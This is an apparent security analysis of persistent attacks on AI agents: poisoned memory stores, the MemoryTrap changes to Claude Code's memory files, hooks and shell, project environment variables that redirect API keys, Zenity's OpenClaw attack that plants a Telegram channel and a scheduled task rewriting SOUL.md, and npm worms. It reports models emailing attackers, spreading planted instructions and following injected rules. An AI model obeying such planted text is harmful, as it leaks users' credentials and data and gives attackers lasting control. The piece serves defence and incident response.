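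Memory attacks are easier when the agent's memory starts empty. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory before running tasks that switched between areas, the share of later tasks affected fell for every system. It fell from 14.3% to zero with Letta, but only from 8.4% to 5.3% with Memora, where the attack still affected 45% of runs at least once. An assistant that someone has used for a year is probably harder to poison than a new one, but how much harder depends on its design.

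Yang and colleagues also traced the attacker's resurfaced text to the entries it came from. With A-MEM and the tuned attack, in 63% of the tasks that retrieved poisoned text, at least some of it came from entries the system had written or rewritten after the attack session. Anyone cleaning up such a store has to search by content, because searching by the date of the attack will miss some of these derived memories.

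### When the agent acts on what it remembers

With most of the memory systems in the table, GPT-5.6 Luna acted on about a quarter of the poisoned entries it retrieved. Tuning the attack text raised this share to 64% with Letta, while the retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%. The results also depend on the model. GPT-5.4 mini, running with Graphiti, retrieved tuned text in 38% of later tasks but acted on it in only 0.3%.

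Pulipaka and colleagues report higher rates for requests on a related topic. In conversation, GPT-5.4 used 42% of the false memories it retrieved, and DeepSeek V4 Pro used 85%. When models worked as agents in a simulated environment built with OpenClaw, the rate ranged from 60% to 89%. The paper's introduction calls this last range a retrieval rate, but it is the rate of use after retrieval, so it doesn't measure how often the earlier steps succeed.

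When Pulipaka and colleagues combined all three steps, the attack succeeded in 41% to 74% of related conversations and in 3% to 66% of related agent tasks, depending on the model. For unrelated requests, the success rate never exceeded 5%. Sonnet 4.6 resisted the attack well in agent tasks almost entirely because it refused to store the memories. It used 60% of the false memories that were already in its context, so it would be much less resistant to a planted memory that reached it by another route.

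Leong examined the gap between storing a malicious instruction and acting on it most directly, testing 29 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic through the companies' hosted services. Each test had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to look up compliance rules in a document store and save them. The store contained a false memo that required the agent to copy outgoing email to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a project update. The attack succeeded if the agent sent an email to the attacker.

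Seven of the models did so in at least 90% of their runs, and eleven more in some runs. GPT-5.4 stored the instruction in all 40 of its runs but never sent the attacker anything. This may be because it ignores bad instructions even when it has stored them.

That conclusion was wrong. The user had asked only for a draft and supplied no content for it, and GPT-5.4 had not sent any emails. In a follow-up, Leong gave the agent three project updates and asked it to send the message. GPT-5.4 then copied the attacker on the email in all 20 runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also scored zero out of 40, did so in six and five of 20 runs, respectively.

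Leong designed the follow-up after seeing the first results. It changed two things at once, so it cannot show whether the missing content or the missing permission to send had held the agents back. But it does show that the zeros in the first results came from the task. For incident response, this means that an agent that has behaved well since a compromise may not have had a chance to misbehave. A fair test has to give it a task in which the planted instruction could take effect.

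The attack's success also varied with what the agent had stored. In the follow-up, GPT-5.6 Sol and Haiku 4.5 copied the attacker in 11 of the 17 runs in which their memory held a plain instruction to forward email. They never did so in the 23 runs in which it held a warning, a note to check the rule first, or no mention of the address. This is only a correlation, but it suggests reading stored entries closely instead of counting them. GPT-5.6 Luna called its save tool in every run but never stored the attacker's address, and Sonnet 5 stored the address only as part of a security warning, yet both would look compromised in a log of memory writes.

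These experiments are easy to get wrong. In an earlier version of Leong's paper, a bug made the agent save each entry's name but lose its content. GPT-5.1 appeared safe in all ten runs with the bug, but leaked in all ten once it was fixed. The corrected tests still used simulated tools. Most models had only ten runs, so a score of zero is compatible with a true rate as high as 28%. The user also told the agent to save whatever rules it found, which made it much easier to get an entry into memory than in the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues.

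### Defences at each step

The obvious time to stop a planted memory is when it is written, before it can do harm. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works against increasingly subtle attacks. A direct attack makes a false claim in a single entry, for example that a company's production system has moved to an address the attacker controls. A split attack spreads the claim over several entries that look harmless individually and mislead the model only when it reads them together. A dormant attack plants an instruction that applies only in a later situation, such as preparing the monthly accounts.

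The experiments covered 1,227 cases on ten models. The table shows the share of cases in which the model ended up doing what the attacker wanted, averaged over the models.

| Defence | Direct attack | Split attack | Dormant attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Consistency check at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Language model judging entries at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
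| Less weight for unreliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
| Combination of writing, retrieval and anomaly checks | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check prevented about 90% of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only a little over half of the split attacks and under two-thirds of the dormant ones. Gao and colleagues attribute this to timing, since a filter that checks entries when they are written to memory does so before the circumstances that make them harmful exist. A stricter filter would start rejecting ordinary memories.

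Split attacks are vulnerable because all their pieces have to be retrieved together. Giving less weight to unreliable sources at retrieval cut their success by two-thirds but barely affected direct or dormant attacks. This defence depends on knowing where each entry came from. The combined defence worked best and barely reduced accuracy on clean tasks, which was 93.8% compared with 94.4% without any defence. However, the test cases were fixed in advance, and a real attacker could adapt to the defence.

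Pulipaka and colleagues show that a defence can lose much of its effect when attackers adapt to it. They used automated search to find defensive instructions that would stop a model from saving memories when text in a document told it to. These cut the write rate for conversational memories on Kimi K2.6 from 95.0% to 6.2%. When they reran the attack search with access to the defended prompt, the rate rose to 64.6%. The same defence kept the rate at zero on Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro even after the attack search was rerun, so it is worth having on some models, but a developer would need to test it on each one.

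Pulipaka and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, to detect documents containing their attack from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers from which it computes its output. They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen poisoned document higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The best probes reading a single layer of the model scored between 0.93 and 0.99, and 125 training documents were enough to exceed 0.95.

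Probes trained on one model did not work directly on another, scoring about 0.5. After a mathematical rotation to align the two models' activations, they scored 0.74 to 0.85, so different models seem to represent the attack in partly similar ways. In a second analysis, successful attacks drew more of the model's attention than failed ones. However, attention alone did not decide the outcome, since GPT-OSS-20B attended to the attack text but never stored the memory.

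These results are promising, but a high AUROC can still mean many false alarms when nearly every document is clean. A probe also needs access to the model's activations, which a customer of a hosted model does not have. It flags a document while the model is reading it, so it cannot find a memory that was planted earlier.

Restricting what memory can do is more reliable but has drawbacks. Das and colleagues tested four defences that work in the memory system itself, and these reduced their attack's success rate to between 0% and 5% in most configurations. The strictest, which has a proof of security, reduced it to zero in all of them. The drawbacks varied widely with the kind of work, and for some tasks they were too severe for the defences to be practical.

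Leong compared six defences on nine open-weight models. Filters that scan the user's messages missed the attack because it arrived in a retrieved document. Small classifiers that scanned the document classified it as harmless, although three frontier models flagged it in all 50 trials each. The only defence that worked was removing the tool that recalls memories, which stopped the attack on eight of the nine models.

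Even that did not always stop the attack. In further tests on a different hosting service, three models that could no longer recall the planted memory searched the document store, found the original memo and followed it. Mistral Large 3 did this in 39 of 40 runs. Deleting a planted memory may therefore achieve little if the agent can still find the document it came from.

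## Claude Code: memory files, hooks and environment variables

The attacks described so far relied on a model or a memory system to save the attacker's text. When an agent keeps its memory in plain files on the user's computer, as Claude Code does, ordinary software can write that text directly. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) found that it was hard to make Claude Code or OpenAI's coding agent Codex overwrite their own memory files with outside content, but that instructions already in those files often worked. In MemoryTrap, a demonstration by Idan Habler, Amy Chang and others at Cisco, installing a software package altered Claude Code's memory and hooks, as well as the user's shell configuration.

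### What MemoryTrap changed

The user asks Claude Code to set up a repository, a shared folder of code. Claude offers to install the packages the repository needs from npm, a registry of JavaScript software. The user approves and confirms in a dialog that they trust the folder. npm lets a package run its own script during installation. Many packages use this for legitimate setup, but Cisco acknowledges that attackers have long abused it. The script runs with the user's permissions, so it can change files outside the project.

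It made three changes, which work in different ways:

- **Memory files.** The script overwrote MEMORY.md, the file of notes that Claude Code keeps for each project, in every project on the machine. In the version Cisco tested, the first 200 lines went into the system prompt. An altered file is a planted memory that loads in every session of that project.
- **A global hook.** The script added a command that Claude Code runs before each prompt in every project, and whose output goes into the model's context. The hook could repeat the attacker's instructions at every prompt, even with memory empty.
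- **The shell configuration.** A shell is the program that interprets commands typed in a terminal. The script edited its start-up file so that the usual command for launching Claude Code also set an environment variable that switches memory on. This line gives the model no instructions and does no harm if the memory files are clean. It is there to reverse the user's decision to turn memory off.

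Cisco doesn't describe its hook rewriting the memory files after someone had cleaned them, but a command with the user's permissions could do so.

### Why partial clean-up fails

The table shows what each obvious remedy would leave behind, based on Cisco's description.

| Remedy | Memory files | Global hook | Shell configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the package and repository | Still load | Still runs | Still switches memory on |
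| Turn memory off | Load again after the next launch from the altered shell | Still runs | Still switches memory on |
| Clean the memory files | Clean, unless the hook rewrites them | Still runs | Still switches memory on |
| Delete the hook | Still load | Gone | Still switches memory on |
| Update to version 2.1.50 | Still on disk, with less authority | Still runs | Still switches memory on |

Removing the package does not undo the attack, because its script has already run and changed files that npm does not manage. Turning memory off also fails, because the hook can still add to the model's context and the shell line turns memory back on at the next launch. This mistake is more understandable, since turning memory off seems to disable the whole mechanism. The shell line would presumably have no effect if a code editor started Claude Code without using that shell, so the same user might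 see the problem in one place and not another.

### The test with the API key

Cisco first planted a harmless instruction to begin every reply with a particular phrase, and Claude complied each time. Cisco took this as confirmation that Claude treats memory as a system-level instruction, but the test doesn't confirm this, because models often follow harmless formatting requests wherever they appear. If the hook was also active, its output could have had the same effect.

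In the next, more serious test, Cisco asked the altered agent where to store an API key, a secret that lets a program use an online service on its owner's account. Developers normally keep keys out of shared code, for example in an environment variable or a secrets manager. The agent recommended putting the key in a source file that would be committed to the repository. It advised against the safer options, offered to create the insecure files, and gave no warning. Anyone with access to the repository could have copied the key.

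This one example shows that the attack can produce dangerous advice, but not how often it does. Gadgil and colleagues ran ten trials of each of their attacks. They planted a rule in Claude Code's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, telling the agent to add code that would read and print the user's private SSH key, a credential for logging in to other computers. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in eight trials and Opus 4.7 in none. A second rule, planted in a file of project preferences, told the agent to install a package version with known vulnerabilities. Haiku complied in all ten trials and Opus in nine. The second rule is closer to Cisco's test because it passes off an insecure practice as a project convention.

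Santos de Moura, Güler and Noller (2026), in *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files*, found a much weaker effect. They wrote instruction files that presented removing defensive checks as good engineering, then gave three combinations of agent and model 36 programming tasks. Compared with runs without the files, the share of secure results changed by −8 to +6 percentage points, in no consistent direction. The agents attempted each task only once per condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but probably not a large one. Claude Code, running Sonnet 5.5, mentioned the file in about two-thirds of its final messages. In one, it told the user that it had left out safety checks because of instructions in CLAUDE.md. Cisco's altered agent gave no such warning, though the two tests used different tasks, files and versions of Claude Code.

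A model that refuses to follow a planted rule may still leave it in place for the next session. When Gadgil and colleagues repeated the SSH attack across several sessions, Opus 4.7 refused every time, yet the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. With another planted rule, Opus typically flagged the text and asked the user whether to delete it. Asking first is reasonable, but if the rule stays in the file and the user later switches to a weaker model, that model will be exposed to it too.

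The instruction can also spread while it remains in place. Haiku added the key-reading code in six of ten first sessions, then in all ten later ones. Gadgil and colleagues attribute the increase to Haiku finding the same code already in the project. In another test, GPT-5.2 moved the instruction to install the vulnerable package into Codex's main instruction file, which the agent loads automatically. As with derived memories, deleting the original text would not remove these copies.

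### What version 2.1.50 fixed

Anthropic released Claude Code 2.1.50 on 20 February 2026, according to *Claude Code v2.1.50* (2026). Cisco reports that this version removes user memories from the system prompt. Models learn in training to give the system prompt more weight than other text, so a planted memory should now be less likely to influence the model. Cisco says the change significantly reduces the risk, but gives no results from repeating the API key test on the new version. Habler, writing for OWASP, calls it the right fix for the attack path his team found, but argues that agents in general still trust local files too readily.

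Claude Code still reads its memory. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, memory is on by default, and the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of MEMORY.md load at the start of every conversation. CLAUDE.md also loads automatically, as a user message after the system prompt. Haiku followed the SSH rule in CLAUDE.md in eight of ten trials, so keeping text out of the system prompt doesn't stop every model from obeying it.

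The update does not remove the attacker's text from memory files on a machine that the package has already altered. The text stays there until the user or Claude edits or deletes it. Anthropic notes that Claude Code deletes old session transcripts after a set period but keeps memory files, so a planted memory can outlast the transcript of the session in which it first appeared. The update also does not affect the hook or the shell line, because neither depends on where memory enters the model's context.

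### Whether to trust everything the user's account does

According to Cisco, Anthropic said it was not responsible for much of the attack, for two reasons. First, it considers the user's account on the machine fully trusted and deliberately lets the user change settings and memories, which means any script running as the user can change them too. Second, the attack requires the user to work with an untrusted repository, and Anthropic holds users ultimately responsible for vetting the software they install.

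There is a good argument for this position. A malicious script with the user's permissions can steal keys and edit shell start-up files without touching Claude Code. It might also replace Claude Code with an altered copy. A check inside the program offers little protection against an attacker who can change the program, and treating the check as a security boundary could give users false confidence.

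Cisco is concerned that, without a strong boundary between an agent's instructions and the files it reads, an attacker who can write to a trusted file can change the agent's behaviour in a way that looks legitimate to the model. Anthropic also seems to expect a lot from users. Someone who approves a package installation has not knowingly agreed to new standing instructions for every project, and in MemoryTrap Claude itself suggested the installation. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Habler argues that organisations should govern an agent's memory as strictly as passwords and identities. He recommends separating system instructions from user data, recording where each memory came from, setting expiry dates, requiring explicit authorisation, and quarantining corrupted entries.

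Both sides accept that a script running as the user can change these files. They disagree about whether the agent should still treat the contents as the user's own guidance. Anthropic's documentation describes a related case. Claude Code asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file tries to import text from outside the project, but it usually loads imports from the user's personal instruction files without asking, on the grounds that the user wrote those files. MemoryTrap shows how an installation script can make that kind of assumption false.

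Codex has an extra check of the sort Cisco wants. According to Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026), Codex records a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each command hook and won't run a new or changed hook until the user has reviewed it. Company-managed hooks are exempt. This check would probably have exposed a hook like MemoryTrap's, unless the script also forged the approval. It covers only the hook's definition, so an attacker could still alter a separate file that an approved hook runs.

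Anthropic is right that such checks can't contain a determined attacker who already controls the account. They would still be worth having because they would force the attacker to do more and give the user a chance to notice. Recording sources helps less if the record is stored beside the memory, where the same script can forge it. A stronger version would keep the record where the user's ordinary programs can't write to it.

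### When a project sets the agent's environment

MemoryTrap used an environment variable to switch memory back on, but variables can do much more. Claude Code also reads them from a project settings file, which a team can share through its repository. Anyone who can change that file may be able to change how the agent runs on every colleague's machine.

*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026), from the security company Check Point, reports three ways to abuse project settings. The first was a hook that ran as soon as the user accepted a trust dialog, although the dialog implied that Claude would ask before executing files. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning. The second used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. A project could approve its own MCP servers, so their start-up commands ran before the user had answered the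 trust dialog. Anthropic fixed that in September.

The third, CVE-2026-21852, used the environment variable ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which sets where Claude Code sends its requests. A malicious repository could set it to the address of the attacker's server. The user only had to start Claude Code in the repository's folder. Claude Code then contacted that server before the user had answered the trust dialog, and every request included the user's Anthropic API key in plain text. Some requests also contained file names and descriptions of recent changes to the code.

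The stolen key could expose colleagues' work too. Anthropic lets several developers, each with their own key, share files in a workspace. Users could not download uploaded files directly, but Donenfeld and Vanunu used a key to ask Claude for a copy of one, then downloaded the copy. They could also add or delete files. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, rates the flaw as medium severity in *CVE-2026-21852* (2026), which may understate the harm to a team that keeps sensitive files in a shared workspace.

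Donenfeld and Vanunu reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December by delaying all network requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Users with automatic updates had received the fix by the time Anthropic disclosed the flaw on 21 January 2026. On that day, MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* record listed no known exploitation.

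The fix stops a repository from taking a user's key before the user trusts the repository. It does not revoke keys already taken, so anyone who opened a suspicious repository with an older version should replace their key. The fix also only delays requests until the user accepts the trust dialog. The redirected address would then presumably take effect, in that session and later ones. The server at that address could read the agent's requests and might also alter the model's replies, which would give the attacker a lasting way to steer the agent without planting any memory.

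### Why a list of forbidden variables stays incomplete

A blocklist of dangerous variable names could include ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL but miss PATH, a standard variable that lists the folders where a computer looks for programs. When Claude Code starts, it automatically runs Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. Researchers at Datadog Security Labs, part of a company that sells monitoring and security software, changed PATH in the project's settings so that Claude Code ran their own program instead. Their program then called the real Git, so the session continued normally.

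The command ran after the user had trusted the project but before they had typed a prompt. The model did not trigger it, and Claude Code did not ask for permission to run it. The project contained no hooks, so someone who checked only for those would have missed the command.

Datadog Security Labs argues that a list of forbidden variable names will always be incomplete, because any program can define a variable that makes it run code. Bash, Node.js and Python, for example, all have variables that can make them load an attacker's file when they start. Claude Code's developers could block every name they know, but the names that matter depend on which other programs the agent starts, and a user may later install a tool that adds a new one. Some of the variables also have legitimate uses. Blocking PATH entirely, for example, would break projects that need it.

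A list of permitted names would avoid this problem but would also block harmless variables that some teams rely on. Datadog Security Labs instead recommend treating the decision to trust a project as permission to run its code. They advise opening unfamiliar repositories in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, since even a careful reviewer can miss something. Criminals have used the same settings files to run code when a developer reopens a project, as in the npm worms of 2026.

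Anthropic has continued to close individual routes. *Claude Code Changelog* (2026) records that version 2.1.51, released four days after the MemoryTrap fix, stopped two other kinds of command in settings from running before the user had trusted the folder. According to Anthropic's release notes of 9 November 2026, Claude Code on Windows now ignores PATH entries that are relative to the current folder or on a network share when looking for programs such as Git. This should block Datadog's method on Windows, but the notes do not mention macOS or Linux. By early December, Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* listed version 2.1.335, so an up-to-date installation includes the memory change and the fixes for all three of Check Point's findings.

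Even with these fixes, much depends on the user's decision to trust a repository. According to Anthropic's documentation, that decision normally covers the whole repository. Claude Code has no equivalent of Codex's separate hook review, so if an attacker later adds a hook through a colleague's compromised account, it may run without a new warning. Non-interactive sessions, which developers use in automated jobs, never show the trust dialog. Claude Code also has an option to start without a project's hooks, add-ons and MCP servers, but it still applies the project's environment variables.

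Disabling all hooks in personal settings can also fail, much as the user's off switch did in MemoryTrap, because a repository's settings take precedence and can turn hooks back on. To prevent this, the user has to disable hooks when launching a particular session. An organisation can also use managed settings, which Anthropic says user and project settings cannot override, apart from a few security-sensitive ones.

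## OpenClaw: a scheduled task that rewrites the agent's instructions

In MemoryTrap, a line in the shell configuration switched Claude Code's memory back on after the user had switched it off. Zenity Labs' *OpenClaw or OpenDoor?* (February 2026) describes a more persistent version of this technique. The security company's researchers got OpenClaw to create a scheduled task that rewrote one of the agent's instruction files every two minutes. If a user cleaned the file, the task would soon restore the attacker's version.

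### An agent that may edit its own instructions

The software developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in late 2025. It quickly gained over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub (McCauley, Schulz and colleagues, *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*, 2026). Users give it tasks through a chat service such as Slack, WhatsApp or Telegram, and it runs continuously with whatever permissions they granted during setup.

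The file SOUL.md sets out the agent's persona, boundaries and tone. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the program copies it into the system prompt on the first turn of each new session, along with several other files from the agent's workspace, the folder where it works. In the default version of SOUL.md, OpenClaw invites the agent to update the file as it learns who it is, and asks it to tell the user about any change. Because the agent is meant to edit SOUL.md, a malicious edit is harder to recognise.

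### From a document to a scheduled task

The demonstration imagines an employee who runs OpenClaw on a Windows workstation with GPT-5.2 and has connected it to the company's Slack and Google Workspace. It goes as follows:

1. **The document.** The attacker prepares a document that begins like ordinary business text and has instructions hidden further down. OpenClaw reads them while carrying out a task for the employee.
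2. **The chat integration.** The instructions lead OpenClaw to connect itself to a Telegram bot that the attacker has already created, and to add the attacker's account to the list of people it obeys. The attacker gets a message confirming that the connection works.
3. **The instruction file.** The attacker can now use Telegram to have SOUL.md changed. The added text directs the agent to fetch further instructions from the attacker's server.
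4. **The scheduled task.** The attacker tells OpenClaw to create a Windows task that writes this text into SOUL.md every two minutes.

After the second step, the attacker no longer needs the document, because they can reach the agent through Telegram. They could even disconnect the employee's Slack without losing access. The company is unlikely to notice, because the new channel runs outside the services it manages. In further demonstrations, the researchers had the agent copy files to their server and delete the originals. They then had it install Sliver, a program for controlling a computer remotely, which would let an attacker keep access without the agent.

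None of this required a software flaw. Zenity Labs withheld the text of the injection and reported no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is. The researchers write that replacing GPT-5.2 with another model would not change the outcome much, and The Decoder's *OpenClaw's OpenDoor problem* reports that the attack works across models. These claims are hard to assess without success rates, because models differed so much in the experiments on delayed attacks. Still, MemGhost's high success rate against OpenClaw makes the first step quite believable. The later steps depend less on deception, because the attacker is by then giving orders as a permitted user.

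### What each removal leaves behind

Suppose a responder finds one of the four components, deletes it and considers the matter closed.

| Deleted | Still in place | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Document | Integration, altered SOUL.md, scheduled task | The attacker carries on as before |
| Integration | Altered SOUL.md, scheduled task | The agent keeps fetching instructions from the attacker's server, which could include one to add a new integration |
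| Altered text in SOUL.md | Integration, scheduled task | The task restores the text within two minutes, and the attacker can use Telegram in the meantime |
| Scheduled task | Integration, SOUL.md as the task last wrote it | The attacker can have the agent create the task again, through Telegram or the server |

Cleaning SOUL.md is the most deceptive of these remedies because it appears to work. Once the responder deletes the attacker's text, a session started then would load the clean file and behave normally. With a two-minute interval, the task restores the text after one minute on average. If the attacker had chosen a one-week interval, the file could stay clean for days, and the responder would probably have stopped checking. If the file stays clean for an hour, the responder can rule out only a task that runs at least once an hour.

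To remove a change that keeps coming back, responders have to stop whatever restores it. They need to know which program last wrote to the file and what started that program. If the file's modification time keeps changing while nobody is editing it, a program is writing to it.

A defender may also have to stop more than one thing. Here the order of removal matters, because the scheduled task restores SOUL.md and the agent can restore the task as long as it takes orders from the attacker.

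Some broader remedies fail too. Uninstalling OpenClaw would presumably leave the task in place, because the task is scheduled in Windows. If the user later reinstalled the agent in the same folder, the task would write the attacker's text into the new SOUL.md. Replacing all the employee's passwords and tokens would not disconnect the Telegram bot, because the bot uses the attacker's token. If the attacker has installed Sliver, it remains after all four components are removed.

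McCauley and colleagues at the security company HiddenLayer got a similar result by a different method. They targeted HEARTBEAT.md, a file of recurring jobs that OpenClaw carries out every 30 minutes by default. When a user asked for a summary of the researchers' web page, the one that misused OpenClaw's control markers, the page got the agent to run a script that added instructions to the file. From then on, the agent regularly checked the researchers' server for commands.

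This attack also repeats, but it doesn't keep rewriting HEARTBEAT.md. Deleting the added lines would end it, unless the attacker had already used the channel to leave something else behind. A responder who sees an agent misbehave at regular intervals can't tell from the timing alone whether a file is causing the behaviour or a separate program keeps changing the file.

McCauley and colleagues argue that an agent should not be able to write its own instructions. They borrow this from "write xor execute", a rule in conventional computing that a program's instructions can't be modified while it runs. They propose a barrier around the workspace that the agent cannot bypass, with the user approving any change to the agent's skills (downloadable extensions), tools or system prompt. This seems right, but the barrier would have to cover more than the agent's file-editing tool, because a script changed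 the file in their demonstration and a Windows task changed it in Zenity's.

### MITRE's four cases

MITRE's investigation of OpenClaw, published on 9 February 2026, covers four cases reported between 25 January and 3 February. One is HiddenLayer's demonstration. In another, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the internet and read the credentials in their configuration files. In a third, researchers published a poisoned skill and exploited flaws in the skill registry to make it look trustworthy. In the fourth, a researcher showed that clicking one malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.

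MITRE mapped the steps of each case to its catalogue and looked for steps that recurred. Those it names are direct and indirect prompt injection, use of the agent's tools, and changes to the agent's configuration. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls such steps "chokepoint techniques" that adversaries rely on. A defence at a step that many attacks share should block more than one of them.

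Attackers change configuration for different reasons. In the malicious link case, the change turned off user confirmation prompts and let commands run outside the sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them. In HiddenLayer's case, it kept the attacker's instructions in future system prompts. Zenity's attack is not among the four, but it uses all of the recurring techniques except direct injection through the original chat, and its configuration changes both give the attacker access and maintain it.

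The evidence that these are the most likely techniques is weak, because it consists of only four cases, all from researchers and all within ten days. The cases show which paths researchers found first in a newly popular program, and criminals may prefer others. MITRE also describes seven techniques as new and unique to OpenClaw but says all of the techniques had already appeared elsewhere, and the two claims are hard to reconcile.

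MITRE lists six defences against poisoned memory and threads, including better logging and separating an agent's components. For changes to an agent's configuration, the technique that gave Zenity's attacker lasting control, it says only that defences are "still under investigation".

### How the maintainers restricted configuration changes

OpenClaw's gateway is the process that routes messages and connects the agent to chat services. The agent has a tool for managing the gateway. At first, this tool could also change the configuration, except for a list of protected settings.

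GitHub Advisory Database's *Agent gateway config mutations could change protected operator settings* (2026), published in April, reports that the list omitted the sandbox policy, the connections to outside tool servers and several other sensitive settings. A model influenced by an injection could change these settings permanently. The maintainers extended the list in version 2026.4.20.

The longer list was still incomplete. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026), OpenClaw had gained new settings faster than the maintainers added them to the list. Some of the unprotected settings affected command execution and credential forwarding, and a malicious change could survive a restart. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones and rejected everything else.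 This is good evidence for Datadog Security Labs' argument that a list of forbidden names stays incomplete, since the maintainers extended theirs and had to abandon it almost immediately.

By late October, the gateway tool could no longer write to the configuration at all, according to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*. To make a lasting change, an agent must now ask a separate built-in setup agent, which accepts only defined kinds of operation. In August, OpenClaw still required the operator to approve every such request, and a "yes" typed in the chat did not count as approval.

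That requirement has since become weaker. According to OpenClaw's November documentation, *Session permission modes*, an agent with Full Access can have permitted changes applied without anyone's approval. Such changes can include installing plugins, and the August documentation did not list chat connections among the settings closed to the agent. An agent with Full Access could therefore probably still add an integration like the one in Zenity's demonstration. An operator can restore human approval, even under Full Access, by setting `autoApproveChanges` to false.

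### What the agent can still do by default

Zenity's attack required the agent to add an integration, edit SOUL.md and create a task in Windows. The table shows how the permission modes treat each action, assuming that the session uses the agent's workspace, that the agent creates the task by running a command, and that no separate sandbox or tool restriction applies.

| Mode | Edit SOUL.md | Run a command on the computer | Make a lasting configuration change |
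|---|---|---|---|
| Read only | No | No | With human approval |
| Ask me | Yes | With human approval, unless the command is on a permitted list | With human approval |
| Auto-review | Yes | If a reviewing language model or a human allows it | With human approval |
| Full Access | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the operator requires approval |

Most surprisingly, the first column shows that the agent can change its own instructions without asking in "Ask me" mode. That mode allows writing anywhere in the session's folder, and SOUL.md is in the workspace. Only the read-only mode removes the agent's file-writing tools. The default SOUL.md includes a request that the agent report its edits, but this is a weak safeguard because an attacker who rewrites the file can delete the request. A Windows task that edits the file doesn't involve the agent at all.

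The stricter modes would still have helped. With "Ask me", the employee would normally have seen a request to create the scheduled task. Without that task, the change to SOUL.md would not have been restored automatically.

Many users probably don't have that protection. According to the documentation shipped with version 2026.5.7, OpenClaw runs commands on the user's computer without approval unless the user tightens the settings. If that is still the default, an unsandboxed installation with no other restrictions counts as Full Access, and the agent can add integrations as well as edit its instruction files. But OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* shows a sandbox as the default, so users would need to check their own settings to know which applies.

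OpenClaw also recommends denying the gateway tool and its own scheduler to any agent that handles untrusted content. This is sensible because the scheduler's jobs continue after the chat that created them ends, but it does not cover tasks created in Windows. Another rule prevents anyone except the owner from using either tool through chat. This offers little protection against instructions hidden in a document, because the agent reads them while working on the owner's request.

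The maintainers have not yet added a check that would detect tampering. As of late November, the threat model still lists verifying the configuration's integrity as a medium-term recommendation. It also rules out vulnerability reports about attacks that consist only of prompt injection and bypass no security boundary. Zenity's attack used only intended features, so it may well fall under that exclusion.

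OpenClaw keeps a history of changes to its main configuration file, including edits made by hand or by other programs, which should help a responder find an unfamiliar integration. The documentation does not include SOUL.md, a separate file, in that history. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells users to stop the gateway, replace credentials, and review logs, transcripts and recent configuration changes. It does not mention SOUL.md or the operating system's scheduled tasks. After an attack like Zenity's, a user who followed only those steps could find and remove the Telegram bot and restart OpenClaw, but OpenClaw could still load the attacker's instructions in the next session.

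## The 2026 npm worms: agent settings that survive package removal

MemoryTrap and Zenity's attack on OpenClaw were demonstrations by researchers. In 2026, criminals used similar methods against real developers. They published malicious versions of popular software packages, which stole credentials and spread to other packages. The malware also wrote start-up entries into the settings of Claude Code and of Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Uninstalling the package left those entries in place. Security companies call the main campaign Mini Shai-Hulud.

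### How an npm package spreads itself

A JavaScript project usually depends on many packages from npm, which depend on others. Developers often specify a range of acceptable versions, so a routine installation picks up small fixes automatically. Until July 2026, npm also ran packages' install scripts by default. Anyone who could publish a new version of a popular package could therefore run code on many computers.

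A worm uses each infected computer to reach more packages. According to Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again*, the August version searched the computer for an npm token (a credential for publishing packages) that worked without two-factor login. It then found every package the token's owner could publish, downloaded the latest version of each, added itself and an install script, raised the version number slightly and published the result.

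The worm could also spread from build servers, the machines that test and publish software automatically. Semgrep's *Children of Shai-Hulud* explains that in May, how the worm spread depended on which credential it had found. It added an install script if it had an npm token, and on a build server it added a dependency that pointed to the attacker's copy of a repository.

The size of the version change affects who receives the malware. Cycode's *No install required* gives an example from August, when the attacker released a malicious version of keyv, a popular data storage library, as 6.0.0. Projects rarely accept a new major version automatically, so this release reached only people who asked for the newest version or had already chosen version 6. The attacker released the malicious version of a related package, cache-manager, as 7.2.10, a small update to 7.2.9 that many projects accepted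 automatically.

### From the SAP packages to keyv

The first Shai-Hulud worm appeared in September 2025. The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign began on 29 April 2026, according to findings from the security company Socket reported in heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack*. Its early targets included packages related to the business software company SAP. Snyk's *TanStack npm packages compromised* (2026) describes the April wave as the first Shai-Hulud wave in which the worm wrote itself into a coding agent's settings.

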